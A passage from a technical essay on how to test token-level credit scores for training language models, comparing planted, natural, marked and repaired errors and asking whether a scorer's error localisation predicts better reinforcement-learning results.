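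The classifier learned from artificial errors, unlike these two methods, which may explain why its results were inflated. R-AIRL's planted-error test has the same overlap between training and testing. But training on different errors doesn't cleanly solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues added 70 examples with natural errors to the classifier's training data, its score on clear-cut coverage errors rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, but its score on clear-cut hallucinations fell from 95.3% to 92.0%.

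### The same mistakes in different places

Planted errors can be of the wrong types and in the wrong proportions. Studying a model's mistakes and imitating them could fix this, but it would not fix every problem with planted errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took this approach with unusual care in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted to teach small language models to notice and fix their own errors when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

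For multiplication, they read the errors two models made, then wrote a program to produce similar ones, such as forgetting to carry a digit or getting one digit wrong. In a fifth of the training solutions, the program replaced each of one to four randomly chosen steps with a wrong step, followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to write the sentence and the correction but not the error.

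To check how well the program imitates models' errors, the researchers collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors for each of three models. They cut each solution just before the first error and had the program produce 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. At least one of these matched the model's error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. In 70% of the Qwen2.5 solutions, more than 15% of the program's versions contained the exact mistake Qwen2.5 had made.

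Then they tested whether the trained models detected errors by cutting off a solution right after its first error and letting the model continue. The natural errors came from a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Noticed artificial errors | Noticed natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
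| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models didn't always fix the errors they noticed. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of artificial errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. Accuracy on whole multiplication problems rose by less than five percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

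The program could reproduce nearly all of a model's mistakes but still left the model unprepared for them, probably because of where it placed errors in the training data. The 95% to 99% figures show that the program could produce the model's mistake when the researchers gave it the step where the model had gone wrong. In the training data, the program chose steps at random, and most of those were steps the model could do. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will detect the error if someone changes 6 × 8 = 48 to 46, because it calculates 48 itself. It won't detect its own error, because it gets 54 again when it checks.

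The researchers also blame this dependence on context, but they did not test that explanation by injecting errors only at the steps where each model tends to fail. They compared artificial and natural errors only for multiplication, so the steep fall on Sudoku may be partly due to injecting the wrong type of error.

This experiment bears only indirectly on testing, because it used planted errors to teach a model to write corrections, while a test uses them to evaluate a score. A model may give a wrong step a lower score without being able to point out the mistake, and the scorer may be a stronger model than the one that made the error. The trained models had also practised on the same kinds of artificial error. Even so, a test of the Gemma model on planted errors alone would have suggested that it detects 83% of mistakes.

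In a token-score test, sampling the planted errors from the model would keep their surprisal low and put them at steps where the model tends to fail. Asking a language model to invent realistic mistakes is less promising. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the output often contained implausible errors or an explicit statement that the model was making a mistake. Better prompts might help, but the researchers found that refining them became much like writing an error program by hand.

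### Scoring errors that someone has marked

Another method is to have someone mark where an unedited response goes wrong, then examine the token scores there. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) did this for self-distillation scores, which depend on how much a hint changes each token's probability. The responses were wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition mathematics by Qwen3-1.7B and the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

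A language model with access to a correct solution read each response and quoted every sentence that contained an error. The researchers kept only the errors that two other judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both accepted. To test whether the judges agreed too readily, they replaced a quarter of the quotations with other sentences from similar positions. For the Olmo responses, Claude Sonnet 5 also selected the original quotations, so GPT-5.2 was the only independent judge.

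A marked response has no correct twin, so the researchers compared the error with sound parts of the same response. They averaged the signal over the 20 tokens after the first wrong sentence, did the same after up to 12 earlier sentences without errors, and calculated

Z = (average after the error − mean of the averages after sound sentences) ÷ standard deviation of the averages after sound sentences

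If the averages after sound sentences have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, an average of −0.30 after the error gives a Z of −1. The researchers used only the first error because later reasoning often contains unmarked errors.

They applied this to two signals. The first is how much the hint changes the model's predictions, which should be larger at an error. The second is the change in the log probability of the tokens the model wrote, which should be negative at an error. The table gives the range of average Z values across three models and three sets of problems.

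| Hint | Size of the change | Log probability of the written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 to +0.21 | −0.41 to +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.63 to +1.20 | −0.90 to −0.29 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.13 to +0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |

The errors barely affected the scores when the hint was a correct solution, but when the hint was a critique by GPT-5.2, both signals moved in the right direction for every model and problem set. The researchers conclude that finding an error requires a search, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while scoring a response. All the critics also had the correct solution, so they had no more information than the scorer.

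The critique can also show the scorer where the error is, because it quotes the sentence that contains it. For Qwen, a critique reduced to its quotations still gave values of +0.69 to +0.94 for the size of the change, close to those for the full critique. The quotations alone lowered the written tokens' probability less, with values of −0.16 to −0.39, compared with −0.54 to −0.90 for the full critique. The size of the change is therefore weak evidence of whether the scorer can find an error unaided, while the fall in the written tokens' probability depends more on the critique's explanation.

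Individual responses vary a lot around these averages, as they did for planted errors. With GPT-5.2's critiques of Qwen's responses, the size of the change at the error was larger than usual in 67% to 75% of responses, but the tokens written there lost more probability than usual in only 46% to 57%.

Marked errors allow less control than planted ones. The wrong sentence and the sound ones contain different words, and all the sound ones come earlier. A model may also be less certain near a mistake, whatever hint it has. The researchers allowed for some of this by subtracting the signal that an irrelevant hint produced and the result of treating a sound sentence as the error. These corrections were needed because, on the hardest problems, a critique of a different problem gave a Z value of up to −0.29 by itself.

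The location is also less certain. GPT-5.2 had the correct solution and could list up to five errors, but it quoted something within five sentences of an accepted error in only 57% to 67% of Qwen's responses. The measure also can't show which token a scorer identifies as the error, because it averages over the 20 tokens after the sentence. By requiring two judges to agree, the researchers selected errors that language models can recognise, so marked errors too may leave out the subtlest mistakes.

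To check the judges, Maniparambil and colleagues repeated the test on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. With GPT-5's critiques as hints, the size of the change again rose at the error for both models they tried, by 1.25 and 0.80. With correct solutions as hints, they describe the signals as flat. But the written tokens had Z values of −0.34 and −0.26, which are in the right direction and larger in magnitude than nearly all the values on machine-marked errors, so this result supports a weak reaction about as well as no reaction.

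### Repairing the blamed step

Another test needs no annotations inside the response. If a scorer has correctly identified the step at fault, repairing that step should improve the outcome more often than repairing another one. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on a language model, Qwen3-8B, that grades exam answers by reasoning through a mark scheme in several steps and then awarding a mark.

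After each step, the researchers had the model predict the final mark and calculated the average of its predictions. A step's score is the amount by which it brings this average closer to the correct mark:

score = distance from the correct mark before the step − distance after it

If the correct mark is 4 and the average falls from 3.5 to 2.1, the step's score is the earlier error minus the later one, 0.5 − 1.9 = −1.4. Like RED's score, this is a difference between successive readings, but it covers a whole step and uses the correct answer.

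For each response that ended in the wrong mark, EDIT shortlisted the steps with the lowest scores. It then moved steps up the list if they seemed to depend little on the mark scheme, the student's answer and the earlier reasoning. It measured this dependence by hiding each of the three in turn and checking how much less likely the step became. The model rewrote the chosen step and finished the response four times, and the repair succeeded if at least one attempt reached the correct mark. For comparison, the researchers also repaired random steps from similar positions and steps chosen by the score alone.

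| Repaired step | Success, history | Success, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Random, similar position | 16.6% | 30.0% |
| Lowest score only | 17.1% | 32.7% |
| Full EDIT method | 22.0% | 33.5% |

The full method beat random steps on both subjects. But the score alone, the part most like a token score, gained only half a point in history and 2.7 points in biology. In history, nearly all the improvement came from checking how much the step depended on its sources. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

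The high success rate for random steps needs explaining, since most of those steps presumably did not cause the wrong mark. When the model rewrote a step, it had the correct mark and a checklist of the points the student had earned. Its instructions forbade it to state the mark, but a rewrite could still push the response towards it. Some continuations would also have reached the right mark without any repair. A control that cut the response before the step and continued without a rewrite would show how many.

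A failed repair is even harder to interpret. The full method produced no corrected response for 62.8% of the wrong attempts in biology and 76.4% in history. The scorer may have picked the wrong step, the model may have written a poor repair, or the response may have contained a second error that one repair could not fix. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because restoring the original words is certain to repair them.

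The repair test measures whether a step affects the outcome, so it suits scores meant to estimate advantage. To adapt it to token scores, one could cut a response just before its lowest-scoring token, sample a different token, and continue from there. One could then compare the success rate with the rate from doing the same at random tokens that have similar positions and about as many plausible alternatives.

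Successful repairs could also supply edited pairs with natural errors. The wrong step and its replacement follow the same text, so a researcher could measure a site drop between them, much as Zhao and colleagues did with SAEPO's 120 repairs. EDIT's rewrites can be up to three steps long, which makes the edit larger than a swapped number and reintroduces differences in wording. The pairs would also include only errors that a single local repair can fix, which leaves out responses that were wrong from the start.

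## Whether passing the test predicts better training

Developers want token scores because they expect that penalizing the right tokens will produce better models. A score that falls sharply at "170" is of little use if training with it works no better than training on the final answer alone. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that training depends on the sign of the scores, that it depends on which tokens get them, and that scorers with larger site drops train better models. Only the last would justify using planted errors to choose a scorer.

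### R-AIRL found errors, but training didn't use their locations

Fanconi and colleagues used R-AIRL to train language models as well as to find planted errors. They used the versions of the classifier that learned from every token or every fifteenth token, and also one that learned from only the last token. The table shows accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems, with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions for comparison.

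| Model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the two denser versions located planted errors better than chance but trained much worse models than the last-token version. The last-token version has only one reading per solution, so it can't locate errors at all. This might suggest that locating errors doesn't help training, or even harms it.

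But the training algorithm never used the locations. It averaged the token scores in each solution and compared that average with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

advantage of every token = (solution's average score − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose one solution has token scores of 2, 2, −1 and −1, and another has −1, −1, 2 and 2. Both average 0.5, so all eight tokens get the same advantage. Shuffling the scores within every solution would not change the update.

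An early error can still lower the average more than a late one, because the score can stay low after the first mistake, as it does in one printed example. But this only changes the size of the penalty on the whole solution, and the correct tokens before the error get the same penalty as the error itself.

The table therefore compares three ways of scoring a solution with a single number. Fanconi and colleagues blame the poor results of the every-token version on misclassified tokens, which make the reward noisy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. They found this problem more common with denser rewards.

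A reward can train a model badly and still be good enough to choose between finished solutions. The classifier behind the 38.4% result raised accuracy to 55.7% when it was used to pick the best of 16 solutions from the model it had trained, so it had learned something about correctness.

Comparing the three base models doesn't show whether finding planted errors predicts better training either. The Llama classifier was the best at finding them, but training on every token left its model 16 points behind the last-token version. The Qwen3 classifier was slightly worse at finding errors, and its model was only 0.8 points behind. To test whether localisation helps, Fanconi and colleagues would have to give each token its own advantage, such as the change in the classifier's score when that token is added.

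### Reversing the sign

SAEPO does give each token its own advantage. Zhao and colleagues add the token score to the usual outcome advantage from GRPO:

advantage(t) = outcome advantage + 2 × standardised token score

If half the solutions to a question are correct, each correct solution has an outcome advantage of about 1. A token in one of them that scores one standard deviation below average gets 1 − 2 = −1, so training discourages it even though the final answer was right.

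On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.56% to 38.68%. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, SAEPO scored higher than GRPO each time, averaging 39.32% to GRPO's 36.03% over three seeds.

Reversing the sign of the token score during training reduced accuracy to 25.48%, about ten points below GRPO without token scores. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 63.2% to 37.8%, while accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems hardly changed. Only one such run is reported, but the fall is far larger than the differences between seeds.

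So the direction of the score matters, but this doesn't show that the score has to be assigned to the right tokens. If tokens in correct solutions score higher on average, reversing the sign also penalises entire correct solutions. With a weight of 2, the reversed score can easily outweigh the outcome advantage. In the example above, the token that SAEPO discouraged would get 1 + 2 = 3.

Another of their experiments suggests that the whole-solution part is important. SAEPO normally standardises the scores of all tokens together. Zhao and colleagues instead standardised the tokens of correct and incorrect solutions separately, which removes any difference in average score between the two groups but keeps the differences between tokens within a solution. Accuracy fell from 38.68% to 36.60%, losing about two thirds of the gain over GRPO. This is only a rough guide to how much of the gain comes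 from placement, because separate standardisation also changes the spread of the scores and the result comes from a single run.

Following the sign of a token score can also harm training when the sign carries little information about correctness. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) examines self-distillation scores, which are based on how a hint changes token probabilities. In 400 responses, hints representing opposite outcomes mostly moved the probabilities in the same direction. When the sign of these changes determined the direction of the update, training quickly collapsed. The paper's method takes the direction from the final answer and gives less credit to tokens whose probabilities change a lot with the hint. It outperformed GRPO on all five benchmarks at both model sizes tested.

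### Shuffling the scores

A more direct test of placement is to keep a response's scores but assign them to the wrong tokens. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, did this with a score that compares two hints, a correct solution and an incorrect one. In its simplest form, the score is

s(t) = ½ (log π(yₜ | x, correct solution, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, incorrect solution, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

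Style changes that both hints cause should largely cancel.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, with step-by-step thinking switched on, to sort words into groups of anagrams. The model trained only on its incorrect responses. There was no separate outcome reward, although a checker decided which solutions could serve as hints. The control run randomly shuffled the token scores within each response, which changed their positions but kept their total, average and spread. After 50 training steps, accuracy on the training problems was 85.5% with the scores in their original places and 62.2% with the scores shuffled.

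They also replaced the scores with averages over blocks of tokens. Learning got worse as the blocks grew, and with one average for the whole response, the model did not improve. The averages are close to zero because positive and negative scores cancel, so averaging also weakens the signal. Shuffling does not weaken the signal, so it is the better control.

Scoring blocks of 10 tokens worked nearly as well as scoring each token individually. For this task, the blame apparently only needs to fall near the right token. Measuring the site drop only at the edited token may therefore be a stricter test than training requires.

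Baumann and colleagues report the shuffling result only for training problems and don't mention repeat runs. Responses ended up averaging 12,200 tokens with the original scores and 6,100 with the shuffled ones, which is close to the initial thinking length of about 6,000. The original scores may have helped by encouraging longer thinking, perhaps by rewarding words that introduce a check, rather than by penalising mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no planted errors.

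The 23-point gap may also overstate how much placement matters for methods like SAEPO. It was measured without an outcome reward and with token scores that averaged near zero, so most of the information was in the scores' positions, and shuffling destroyed it. If SAEPO's scores were shuffled, the outcome advantage would still guide training.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) presents a method for tasks with several rewards, such as following several instructions at once. The method estimates how much each token affects each reward and concentrates that reward's credit on the tokens that affect it most. When the researchers shuffled the token weights within each response but kept the outcome rewards, the gain over their baseline disappeared.

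They also checked whether the weight fell in the right places, which are known because the program that checks an instruction reads a specific part of the response. When the instruction was to end with a particular phrase, that phrase got 40% of the weight but made up only 4% of the tokens. When quotation marks were missing, the weight moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. The same method passed this test of location and lost its gain when the locations were scrambled. This supports the claim that placement matters, but a single method can't show whether more accurate placement leads to larger gains.

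### Does a larger site drop mean a larger gain?

*CreditFilter* (2026) shows that a scorer can improve training without a site drop. The method weights tokens by their entropy rank within the response. Entropy depends only on the earlier text, so it is the same whether the next token is "180" or "170". A planted error can change the weight at its own position only slightly, by changing how later tokens rank, so the site drop is close to zero if the outcome reward stays fixed. Yet on two sets of AIME problems, all three CreditFilter runs beat all three runs of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't use these weights.

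In theory, a large site drop doesn't guarantee better training either, because reward shaping can enlarge the drop without changing the optimal policy. The remaining question is whether site drops predict training gains among the scorers researchers use in practice.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with SAEPO and with three other token-level methods added to GRPO. KTAE, which counts how often each token occurs in correct and incorrect solutions, reached 34.73%. THR, which weights tokens by how they affect the likelihood of correct answers, reached 36.72%. GTPO, which uses entropy, reached 27.50%. But they ran the planted-error test only on SAEPO, and one site drop isn't enough to show whether passing the test predicts better training across the four methods.

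They also trained with many variants of SAEPO's scorer, changing the layer it reads, the number of active features, the similarity measure and the kind of encoder. Including the standard version, there are 20 scorers, and the models trained with them have accuracies from 35.40% to 40.12%. Measuring each scorer's site drop on the same 304 planted errors would need no further training. The 20 accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 between seeds for the standard version, so random variation would weaken any correlation between site drop and accuracy but not hide it completely. A correlation above about 0.44 would be statistically significant.

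These variants all work similarly, so a fuller test would compare methods that differ more. It could include RED, DPO, TLCR, R-AIRL's every-token classifier, SAEPO and Baumann and colleagues' score, along with entropy weights as an example with almost no site drop. The researchers would use the same starting model and mathematics problems for every method, and freeze each scorer before training so that training uses the scorer they tested.

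Researchers would first score the same edited pairs with every method and record the site drop, the drop adjusted for neutral edits, and how closely the drops follow changes in continuation success. They would also record how well each method finds natural errors.

Training would then use the same outcome advantage for every method. To isolate placement, the researchers would subtract each response's average token score, so that the scores add up to zero, and rescale them to the same spread. They would train once with the scores in their original places and once with the scores shuffled within each response:

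placement gain = accuracy with original scores − accuracy with shuffled scores

Suppose accuracy on new problems is 36% with outcome rewards alone, 35% with shuffled scores and 38% with correctly placed scores. The placement gain is the difference between the last two, 3 points, although the method beats outcome rewards by only 2. The main result would be the correlation between site drop and placement gain across methods. Response length should also be recorded, and further runs could limit it equally for every method.

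Tests of whether the scores improve training should also control for surprisal, because a scorer might help by concentrating credit on unusual tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) shows how to do this in an experiment that replaced tokens in the actions of an agent playing a text-based household game. In actions that had earned positive credit, replacing tokens that held a large share of the credit lowered performance by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing tokens that held a small share. Among tokens with similar surprisal, the gap was still 10.2 points. This suggests that the credit reflected more than how unusual the tokens were, but the experiment measured the tokens' effect on the agent's performance, not the benefit of training with the scores.

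With seven methods, three seeds and two placements, the test needs 42 runs, plus three with outcome rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues' SAEPO runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 6.4 hours each on one graphics processor. At that rate, all 45 runs would take about 290 hours, not counting tuning each method.

With only seven methods, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The researchers could add weakened versions of each scorer by averaging its scores over blocks of 10 or 100 tokens. If the site drop and the placement gain shrank together, that would be better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across methods that differ in many other ways. If the gain remained after averaging over 10 tokens but the site drop nearly vanished, the test should measure the drop over a wider stretch of text.
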